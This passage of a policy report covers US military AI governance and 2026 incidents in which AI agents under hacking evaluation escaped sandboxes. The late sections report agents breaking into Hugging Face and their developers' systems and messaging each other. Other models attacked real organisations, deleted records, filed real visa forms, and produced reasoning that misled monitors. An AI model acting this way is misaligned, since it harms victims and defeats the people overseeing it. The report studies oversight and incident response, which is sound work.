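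The bill would also explain more fully what human judgment requires. Operators would need ways to supervise and stop a system, with a fail-safe that restores manual control. The system would have to record which targets it selected and why. These requirements are better than the word "appropriate" alone because an inspector can check whether the records exist. But NOTUS notes that the bill still doesn't specify what human judgment would look like.

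Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Exercise planners could base scenarios on its records. The bill would also ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the department. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's provisions.

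### No new public version

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text and kept it internal. If it did finish one, the law would still require it to notify the defence committees, so some members of Congress might know about changes that the public does not. For now, the public can judge the policy only by the 2023 text.

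Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the armed forces' use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it is due to begin initial operations by October 2027. The command is meant to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying equipment. Under the 2023 directive, the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit new weapons for review. If the new command is to develop its own weapons, a revised directive should add it to that list.

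### The change to targeting doctrine

The Pentagon did revise a related text in 2026, its joint doctrine on targeting, which covers the whole process of finding and choosing targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the results. Bloomberg revealed the revision on 25 June, based on internal documents. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language summary of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon approved the doctrine in April without publishing it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) partly confirms this by announcing that the service's own targeting doctrine now includes updates from the joint publication.

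Only the 2018 edition is public, so the new wording is known from press quotations. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) repeats the most important one, which describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as an evolution from today's systems. Wondrasek concludes that a human will no longer always pull the trigger, but the quotation doesn't establish this, because an AI that starts a search for a missile launcher or requests a closer picture from a drone has initiated an action without firing anything. Amoussou's summary is more careful and describes AI starting certain steps in the process under human supervision. A defence official also told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

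The sentence may not describe current practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), the manual on writing joint doctrine, introduced a "futures chapter" in November 2025, five months before the Pentagon approved the new targeting doctrine. A remark about how systems will evolve would fit in such a chapter, but only the full text would show whether the sentence appears in one.

Even on the cautious reading, the change matters because the person monitoring the software has less time and less information with which to object if it starts more of the steps. Conventional strike planning involves many specialists who can catch each other's mistakes, while an AI's reasoning may be almost impossible to follow, an analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Critics at a hearing in Washington in September similarly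 warned that AI targeting may move too fast for humans to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

This kind of change can also bypass the protections in the directive. Software that recommends targets to a planner isn't necessarily a weapon system, so the senior review may not apply to it. The laws on notifying Congress of waivers and changes to Directive 3000.09 don't cover targeting doctrine either. The Pentagon could therefore give AI a larger part in choosing targets without asking for a waiver. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) includes questions for defence officials on AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

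A representative of the Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from military operations and on progress in AI. That explanation does not include exercises. Lessons from exercises may also have informed the revision, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### Where an exercise could enter

The 2023 directive doesn't require a tabletop exercise at any stage. It mentions exercises only in its definition of fielding, which excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments". This exclusion is useful because it lets forces try out a weapon in a live exercise before the second senior review and give the reviewers the results.

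Before a weapon is fielded, the three officials have to verify that the controls, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgment. Results from a live exercise could be strong evidence of this. Unlike a tabletop, a live exercise could show whether an operator who supervises 40 drones notices that one is heading for a hospital, and whether the order to stop reaches the drone in time.

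The directive's testing rules also leave room for red-team exercises. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", so testers need somebody to play an enemy who changes tactics. A red team could do this by jamming signals, building decoys or trying to provoke the kind of incident that Gallego described. The directive leaves the method to the testers. Funding may be a problem, because the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would have cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang.

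A tabletop would be most useful in the annual review that NSPM-11 ordered, because that review concerns the rules as well as individual weapons. In one possible scenario, an enemy jams the radio links to a group of drones whose operators normally choose every target, and the commander wants to let the drones choose for themselves. The players would have to recognise that this makes the drones autonomous weapons, find one of the four officials who can request a waiver, and explain to the Deputy Secretary why the need is urgent. The organisers could add an inject in which the players learn that the new software has had no realistic testing, which the waiver doesn't excuse. The players might well discover that the testing takes longer than getting the signatures, in which case a faster waiver would do little to help the commander.

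There is no public sign that the Pentagon has used an exercise in this way. No public waiver or revision of the directive cites an exercise, although the notices to Congress aren't routinely published and could cite one. The US Army's tabletop on a Pacific war did lead officials to discuss giving AI agents more autonomy, but only in cyber defence, which the directive excludes.

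## The Pentagon board that waives rules for AI, and the June 2026 presidential memorandum

The waiver in Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon skip one kind of review for one kind of weapon. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has also had a board that can waive many of its other rules on AI, and in June the President issued a memorandum replacing the general rules on AI in national security. An exercise's findings could lead to changes through either route, but neither the strategy that created the board nor the memorandum cites an exercise.

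### The Barrier Removal Board

The board comes from an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. The Pentagon, which has used the name Department of War alongside its legal name since September 2025, aims to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", in areas from battle management to office work, and calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release.

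A single sentence directs the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, then Emil Michael, to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth described a "barrier removal SWAT team" in a speech at SpaceX that month and said it could take problems to the Deputy Secretary.

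The strategy doesn't specify who sits on the board, what evidence it needs, how long a waiver lasts or whether anyone must tell Congress. The limits of the board's power are also unclear. Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, so on a plain reading the board could waive even the parts that the directive's waiver clause leaves in force, such as the requirement for human judgment. The directive reserves its waiver for the Deputy Secretary, who outranks the under secretary. The Pentagon may well think this already prevents the board from waiving the directive, but it would be safer to say so in writing.

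The strategy lists the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including obstacles in data sharing, authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. An authorisation to operate is an official's decision that a system is secure enough to run on a government network. Testing checks whether a system works as intended, certification formally confirms that it meets a standard, and contracting rules govern how the department chooses suppliers and on what terms. These steps all take time, but they also give someone a chance to reject a bad system.

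The board can waive only non-statutory rules, which matters because many of these requirements are part law and part policy. For example, federal law requires agencies to protect their computer systems, but the department decides much of the procedure. The board could therefore excuse a project from a form or a second review, but not from securing the network. Congress also put nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), and some of them require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its use of AI.

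The board can't waive those duties, but according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the Pentagon had missed three deadlines by August. These were for things the act provided for: a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a body to assign responsibility for overseeing it.

No specific decision by the board appears to be public. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with starting to clear away rules that should have gone long ago, but they don't name any waivers. The department's results since January are mixed. On 1 May it raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, though Kane and Chaudhry connect this with the dispute with Anthropic rather than with the board. The pace-setting projects missed their July deadline for a first demonstration.

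The Pentagon's portal for general staff use, GenAI.mil, also expanded more slowly than Hegseth had promised. In the January speech, he announced that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join it later that month. Grok and ChatGPT both arrived on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing. Outsiders can't tell whether the board chose to leave that testing alone or was unable to speed it up.

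### Exercises that don't use AI

Under the strategy, the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who analyses the Pentagon's spending, is also to review exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" for a "resourcing adjustment", presumably a cut in most cases. The strategy doesn't define "meaningfully", and no cut under this rule is publicly known.

The policy makes sense because troops who first use their AI tools in a war will probably trust them too much or too little. But it also encourages organisers to add an AI tool to an exercise whose objectives don't need one, whereas the HSEEP manual has planners start from the objectives. It is less clear how the policy applies to a tabletop about an AI failure, since the players may use nothing more advanced than a telephone. The Pentagon could easily solve this by counting such an exercise as one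 that incorporates AI.

Exercises in which a unit practises working by hand are at greatest risk, although both RAND's and CSIS's exercises pointed to a need for manual backups. Congress may also want units to practise this. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects troops' ability to keep essential skills, and the obvious way to do that is to watch them work without AI for a day.

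### Speed against oversight

The argument for the board is that slow approval is itself a military risk. The strategy describes military AI as a race and directs officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". (AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but the strategy doesn't define it.) Kane and Chaudhry report that an authorisation to operate can take 12 to 18 months, while the most advanced models change every few months. By the time officials approve a model, its maker may have replaced it several times. In a mid-2026 survey Kane and Chaudhry cite, no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting an authorisation in under six months.

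Complaints about slow approval predate the strategy. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, identified 13 internal barriers to innovation and made 17 recommendations to address them. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, likewise argues that the department has historically failed at adopting technology rather than inventing it. Both support the view that approval is too slow, but neither establishes that waivers are the best remedy. A waiver speeds up one project without changing the slow process that the next one will face.

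*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 paper from the George Washington University law school, argues against the board on the grounds that the strategy treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade-off, and so turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. A project manager who wants to skip a test normally has to explain why, but once the test counts as a blocker, the testers may have to justify keeping it. Similarly, the strategy already gives an office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office seven days to justify the refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

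That under secretary also receives monthly reports on how quickly the AI projects are moving, and may therefore give too little weight to dangers that don't appear in measures of speed. One improvement would be to give the Pentagon's operational testing office a seat on the board and the right to record a dissent.

The law paper also warns that the Pentagon is losing the acquisition staff who would have to use the new discretion well. Oversight offices are short of staff too. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported GAO's finding that the office responsible for the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth cut the operational testing office's staff by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100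 programmes from its oversight list. These shortages matter because the board can't sensibly decide to skip a check unless somebody can explain what the check might find.

Kane and Chaudhry illustrate the danger with the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries worked largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. But the Patriot had been tested for decades, so the example also shows that testing isn't enough. It supports training operators to question a machine at least as strongly as it supports keeping every approval rule.

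Their proposed solution is more persuasive because it separates two checks that the strategy groups together. A security review checks whether software would endanger the network it runs on, and they would speed this up by granting provisional approval and then monitoring the software continuously. A capability evaluation checks whether the software does what its seller claims, and they would keep it independent however quickly the security review went. In 2024 tests, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and nobody has published newer figures. Getting such a system onto a network a year earlier is an advantage only if somebody has checked that it is good enough. The board could apply this distinction by waiving parts of the security paperwork without waiving capability tests.

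### The replacement of NSM-25

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to more of the government than the Pentagon's strategy does, including the intelligence agencies and other departments that run national security systems. It rescinded National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance.

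That guidance included a framework that banned some uses of AI and required minimum safeguards, such as a risk assessment and realistic testing, for other high-impact uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would, for example, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The Pentagon's strategy doesn't require the board to state its reasons or limit a waiver to one system.

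*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 only nominally supports constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and its policy section calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. But it has no list of high-impact uses with required safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defends the repeal of NSM-25 by arguing that it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

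Two former Pentagon officials found the change less dramatic. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change". Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, thought the memorandum emphasised the right things about testing and control. They are right about its aims, but the change in procedures matters because it is harder for an inspector to check whether an agency has valued reliability than whether a risk assessment exists.

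A new policy could restore some of these procedures. NSPM-11 assigned the drafting to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for such systems. They are to keep the policy as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's guidance on AI in the rest of the government. That guidance has minimum practices for high-impact AI and a procedure for waiving them, so the new policy could resemble the old framework.

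### Exceptions for companies that don't comply

NSPM-11 also created a separate waiver for contracts. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor. One of these policies is that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves.

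An agency head may make an exception for up to a year if national security makes the relationship necessary. Possible reasons include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency must reduce the risks and supervise the company more closely. The agency head must report each exception to the White House within 30 days and can't delegate the task.

The memorandum's rules on exceptions are stricter than those for the Barrier Removal Board because each exception has an end date and a senior official who answers for it. However, the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public about an exception, and it doesn't prohibit a new exception when the old one expires.

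Anthropic is the obvious company this could apply to. Breaking Defense noted that the NSA was reportedly using the company's Mythos model and that the memorandum allows a waiver for such cases. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told the outlet that the policy would last only if officials wrote it into individual contracts. The legal dispute was ongoing in October. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that 17 former officials had filed a brief with the federal appeals court, warning that the court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

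The policy on disabling systems, which is meant to stop a supplier from switching off a model during a war or a contract dispute, could also complicate an emergency. If a model starts to misbehave, its supplier may notice first but would need government approval to shut it down. If nobody has decided who can give that approval outside working hours, the rule could prolong the accident. A tabletop exercise with the supplier would be a cheap way to check whether this has been decided.

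### Joint red-team exercises

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The NSA's AI Security Center is to help protect the companies' technology from threats including malicious distillation, in which somebody trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. Joint AI red-team exercises are one of several forms a partnership may take, and are not required.

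The memorandum doesn't require an after-action report or connect these exercises to the Barrier Removal Board. It does require agency heads to review their AI guidance every year, and findings from a joint exercise could be useful in that review. The companies would have to agree to share the findings, though, and may be reluctant to give a customer a list of weaknesses in their products.

### The policies due by autumn 2026

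NSPM-11 set deadlines of 3 September (90 days) and 3 October (120 days). No agency appears to have published any of the main policies by early December.

| Due | What NSPM-11 ordered | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update of Directive 3000.09 | No new version |
| 3 September | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | No published policy |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Secret |
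| 3 September | Roadmap for secure computing, including a test range for AI | No published roadmap |
| 3 October | Faster procurement of advanced models | No published procedures |
| 3 October | Training curriculum on AI | Pentagon still developing basic training requirements |
| 3 October | Joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | No published strategy |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | No published methods |

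The agencies may have met the deadlines even where no documents have been published, because White House officials review the risk strategy and the testing methods before publication, and agencies may keep some of the methods secret. The evidence on training is better. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported on 7 December that a Pentagon training board was still working on "very basic" requirements. That work may be separate from the curriculum, but it suggests that the curriculum is not complete either.

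The governance policy may have started slowly. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported in June that the President had just re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the two bodies responsible for writing the governance policy.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes other Pentagon guidance on AI, which took effect on 8 September, five days after the first deadline. Nothing public connects this guidance with NSPM-11 or the board, and the timing alone does not show that either led to it.

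The delay also affects exercises. Evaluators of a tabletop on how an intelligence agency handles a failing AI system would want to compare the players' actions with the new governance policy and the baseline security practices.

### An illustration: robots that nobody can order shut down

The following invented exercise shows what a waiver can fix. A Pentagon tabletop begins with hostile software taking over delivery robots in and around a naval base. The Navy owns some of the robots and a military contractor owns others, but most belong to a private company that does no business with the government. The players find, as RAND's players feared, that nobody can order all the robots shut down, for several different reasons.

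| What stops the players | What would fix it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that can find infected robots isn't authorised for the base's network | Waiver | Barrier Removal Board |
| The engineers who know the robots' AI model work for a company that the Pentagon must stop using | Contract exception of up to a year | Defense Secretary |
| No officer has the job of stopping the Navy's own robots | Revised doctrine and a playbook | Pentagon |
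| The contractor has no duty to stop its robots on request | New contract terms | Pentagon and the contractor |
| The private company refuses to stop its robots | New law, unless an existing power applies | Congress |

Waivers help with the tool and the engineers because the players know what they need and a rule keeps them from using either. Timing is still a problem, since the board meets monthly and the robots are already moving. The board could escalate the request, but preparing the waiver in advance would be better. The waiver might, for example, let the tool run on the base's network for 72 hours while a security engineer watches it.

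A waiver can't help with the Navy's own robots, because there is no rule to waive. No officer in the exercise has the authority to act, so somebody has to write that authority into doctrine. The playbook could then let the base's duty officer stop the robots for six hours and require a more senior officer to approve any extension. For the contractor's robots, the Pentagon can require the contractor to shut them down under new contracts, but it generally needs the contractor's agreement to add that requirement to an existing one.

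The private company is the hardest case. The Pentagon can't give itself power over private property by waiving or rewriting its own rules, and it is unclear whether the President's existing emergency powers cover robots. The Senate committee's draft bill would require ways to stop military systems, which doesn't help with a private company's machines. A new law would have to specify who can order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long, and whether the owner gets compensation. Since federal law restricts the military's role in domestic law enforcement, Congress might reasonably give the power to a civilian department.

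The after-action report should therefore list these obstacles separately. If its only finding is "unable to shut down robots", the board could waive the rule on the tool and somebody might mark the finding as resolved, even though the private company could still refuse in the next crisis. The Pentagon's lessons-learned process allows this mistake.

### How the same exercise could remove a safeguard

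Suppose the organisers add an AI agent that can disconnect an infected robot within seconds, and a Pentagon rule that an officer must confirm each disconnection. In the scenario, the officer takes four minutes to answer and a robot kills two sailors. The after-action report could accurately record that the players lost two people while waiting for confirmation. A supporter of the agent could take that report to the Barrier Removal Board, which could waive the rule because it is not set by statute.

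But the organisers decided that the officer would be slow and the agent would be right. In a different inject, the agent could mistake a hospital's medicine carts for infected robots, and the officer's refusal to confirm would keep the patients supplied. The same players might then leave convinced that the rule must stay. Neither version measures how often the agent makes mistakes. That requires testing, which the strategy lists among the blockers.

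Officials draw such lessons from exercises. After the US Army's tabletop exercise on a war in the Pacific, they considered giving AI agents more autonomy in cyber defence. That conclusion may have been sound, and there is no sign that the organisers wrote the scenario to produce it. But before the board removes a safeguard because of an exercise, it should ask for test results and have players face both a slow officer and a mistaken agent.

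The board should also ask whether a faster safeguard would work. In the invented exercise, the agent could disconnect a robot for ten minutes while an officer decides whether to keep it disconnected. That would stop a dangerous robot almost immediately and limit how long a mistake could interrupt the hospital's supplies.

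## The 2026 incidents in which AI models entered real systems

In 2026, while AI developers were testing how well their models could hack, some of the models broke into the computers of real organisations. OpenAI disclosed the first known case on 21 July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed others later that summer. Exercises can be checked against these incidents because no planner chose the culprit, the pace or the damage.

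### What the models did

Developers test a new model's hacking skills before release because the result affects which safeguards it needs. They usually switch off some of its safeguards to see what it can do, and run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems.

On 8 July, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their sandbox. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Axios,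 *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had left a live connection. The models therefore didn't have to escape the test environment to reach real systems. They had instructions to attack a fictional target but attacked real organisations instead. In its September assessment, Anthropic counts four such incidents. In one, the model took user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. In another, the model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

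*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and other companies have also said their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic's widest search, of about 481 million records of model activity, found only its four cases at that level of severity. If the higher estimates are right, most of the escapes must have been milder or happened at other companies.

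Some incidents did not involve a faulty sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

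### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. According to its technical report, in May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared system and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

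On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out the shared system, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents got out by another route.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and stopped the test. It informed the public on 21 July.

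OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop one test. It reported that it shut down all work with the family of research models on 23 July, ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Finding everything took nine days, even though OpenAI owned the machines and wanted to stop. There is no sign that the models resisted.

The decision on 27 June is the most instructive part of this history because the staff had an alert and knew which test had caused it, but apparently had no rule for when such behaviour should end a run. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents later escaped through a different flaw. But a proper investigation in June would have given OpenAI's leaders a chance to learn that the agents were communicating,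 which those responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped in early July.

### How Anthropic found out

Anthropic searched the records of its tests only because of what OpenAI had published. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on Thursday 23 July, and the company stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding signs of internet access. It had identified three incidents by Friday. On Monday it told Irregular and began notifying the three victims, and it published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

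Anthropic published its July account only a week after it began searching its records, but the earliest of the three incidents it reported dated from April. It found the fourth incident, from January, only in August because the first search, which used AI agents to go through about 141,000 records, had missed a set of tests. In the July account, Anthropic lists those it told about the incidents. No government agency is among them, though the company may have told one privately. The compulsory incident regime that researchers proposed in 2025 would give a developer 24 hours to notify the government.

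Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, mainly because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as simulated. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. When researchers reran parts of the worst incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its output. The company deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a government that had acted on the July account would have concentrated on network settings and might not have addressed the models' behaviour.

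Both companies brought in outside researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the outside findings came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, and that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Critics told Congress and the press that the companies rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups and should use established incident response firms. The objection has some merit for network evidence, but a firm that is good at tracing human intruders may have little experience of working out why a model kept going.

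### The White House response

Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by 5 August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a list of ways to escape a sandbox would help attackers. But a future victim can't plan its response around measures it doesn't know about, and outsiders can't rehearse them.

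On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The omission is strange, given CISA's playbook and its contacts with AI companies.

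Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which has 120 days to report. According to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), its subjects reportedly include how companies report AI incidents and how the US government should respond. The task force has already told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly, but it is unclear what would happen to a developer that failed to disclose an incident.

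At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael to design the reporting process. Michael is also responsible for the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. This could be useful, because reports of real failures would reach the person who decides which safeguards to relax. The danger is that he also tracks how fast the Pentagon's AI projects are moving, and an incident report is usually a reason to slow a project down.

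A separate federal rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to CISA. It was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about Anthropic's incidents, because the victims hadn't noticed the break-ins and only the developer could have reported them.

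### Ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, the day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Perhaps most usefully, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. It also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

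The 2026 definition covers an agent that works as built but against its operator's wishes, a case that earlier official wordings handled badly. CISA's definition for the June 2024 exercise, as quoted by SecurityWeek, covered only threats to AI systems, to systems that AI had enabled or created, and to the information on them. That fits the damage inside OpenAI better than the break-in at Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models had neither enabled nor created. In the 2026 definition, the AI is the source of the harm, which need not involve computer security. The agencies give unauthorised payments and movements of machinery as examples, and the visa forms would presumably count too.

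Without the word "implicit", a developer could argue that the models only followed instructions, because Anthropic had told them to break into something and had set no limits on where to look. An attack in which an outsider tricks the agent doesn't count as a control incident, because the agencies treat the outsider's message as an instruction.

The agencies don't match their ten practices to particular events, but most have a clear counterpart in what happened.

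| Stage | Practice | A related event in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Anthropic's tests had an internet connection by mistake |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond | OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Anthropic found a January break-in in August |
| Detect | 4. Check and secure the monitors | Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor in a later trial |
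| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Anthropic's first search missed a set of records |
| Respond | 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity | OpenAI found another model version to shut down after nine days |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed tests a day before the agents got out |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence |
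| Report | 9. Notify the government | Anthropic reported the visa forms |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search |

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. When Anthropic tried some new monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. The agencies therefore warn against relying on AI alone for monitoring. According to Johnson, they also want companies to have shutdown policies, and executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks.

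The guidance's second practice recommends that organisations run "drills and simulations" covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies also advise having people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but using AI only where a stray action couldn't harm a critical system. The guidance calls for a policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, in effect a playbook with some steps automated.

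In their introduction, the agencies name existing NIST cybersecurity standards as the basis for the practices and refer to the novel problems that the incidents raise, but they don't credit a tabletop exercise. Staff who took part in CISA's exercises may well have influenced the text, but only the link to the summer's events is clear. The timing also recalls Solar Sunrise, the 1998 intrusion that pushed the Pentagon to act on an earlier exercise. CISA produced a playbook about seven months after its first AI exercise, while the three agencies produced this guidance less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure.

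CISA has since issued advice for organisations affected by such intrusions. Eddy (2026) reported on the advice in early December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

### Rehearsing the day after

OpenAI and Anthropic have been holding their own exercises, the "day after" scenarios that Curi described in October. These start once everybody knows something terrible has happened, and they include a public revolt against the industry.

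It makes sense for executives to prepare for that day, since they would have to answer to governments and an angry public at once. But the most important decisions in the summer came earlier, when hardly anyone knew anything was wrong, and fairly junior staff made at least one of them. An exercise based on 27 June would give an on-call engineer an ambiguous alert during a test that colleagues want to finish. The organisers could then see whether the engineer stops the run, whom they call and how much the executives learn. In a second exercise, a developer and its testing partner could discuss who checks that a sandbox is sealed, which might have exposed Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular in an hour.

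### The scenarios and the events compared

RAND's Robot Insurgency is the natural comparison, because its players also faced AI agents that had acted on their own.

| | Robot Insurgency | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the attack | Everybody, once people died | Hugging Face | Anthropic, up to seven months later |
| Time to identify the source | A week | About a week after the break-in | The source came forward |
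| Harm | 26 deaths and failing services | Stolen credentials, data and code | Stolen data and credentials, deleted records |
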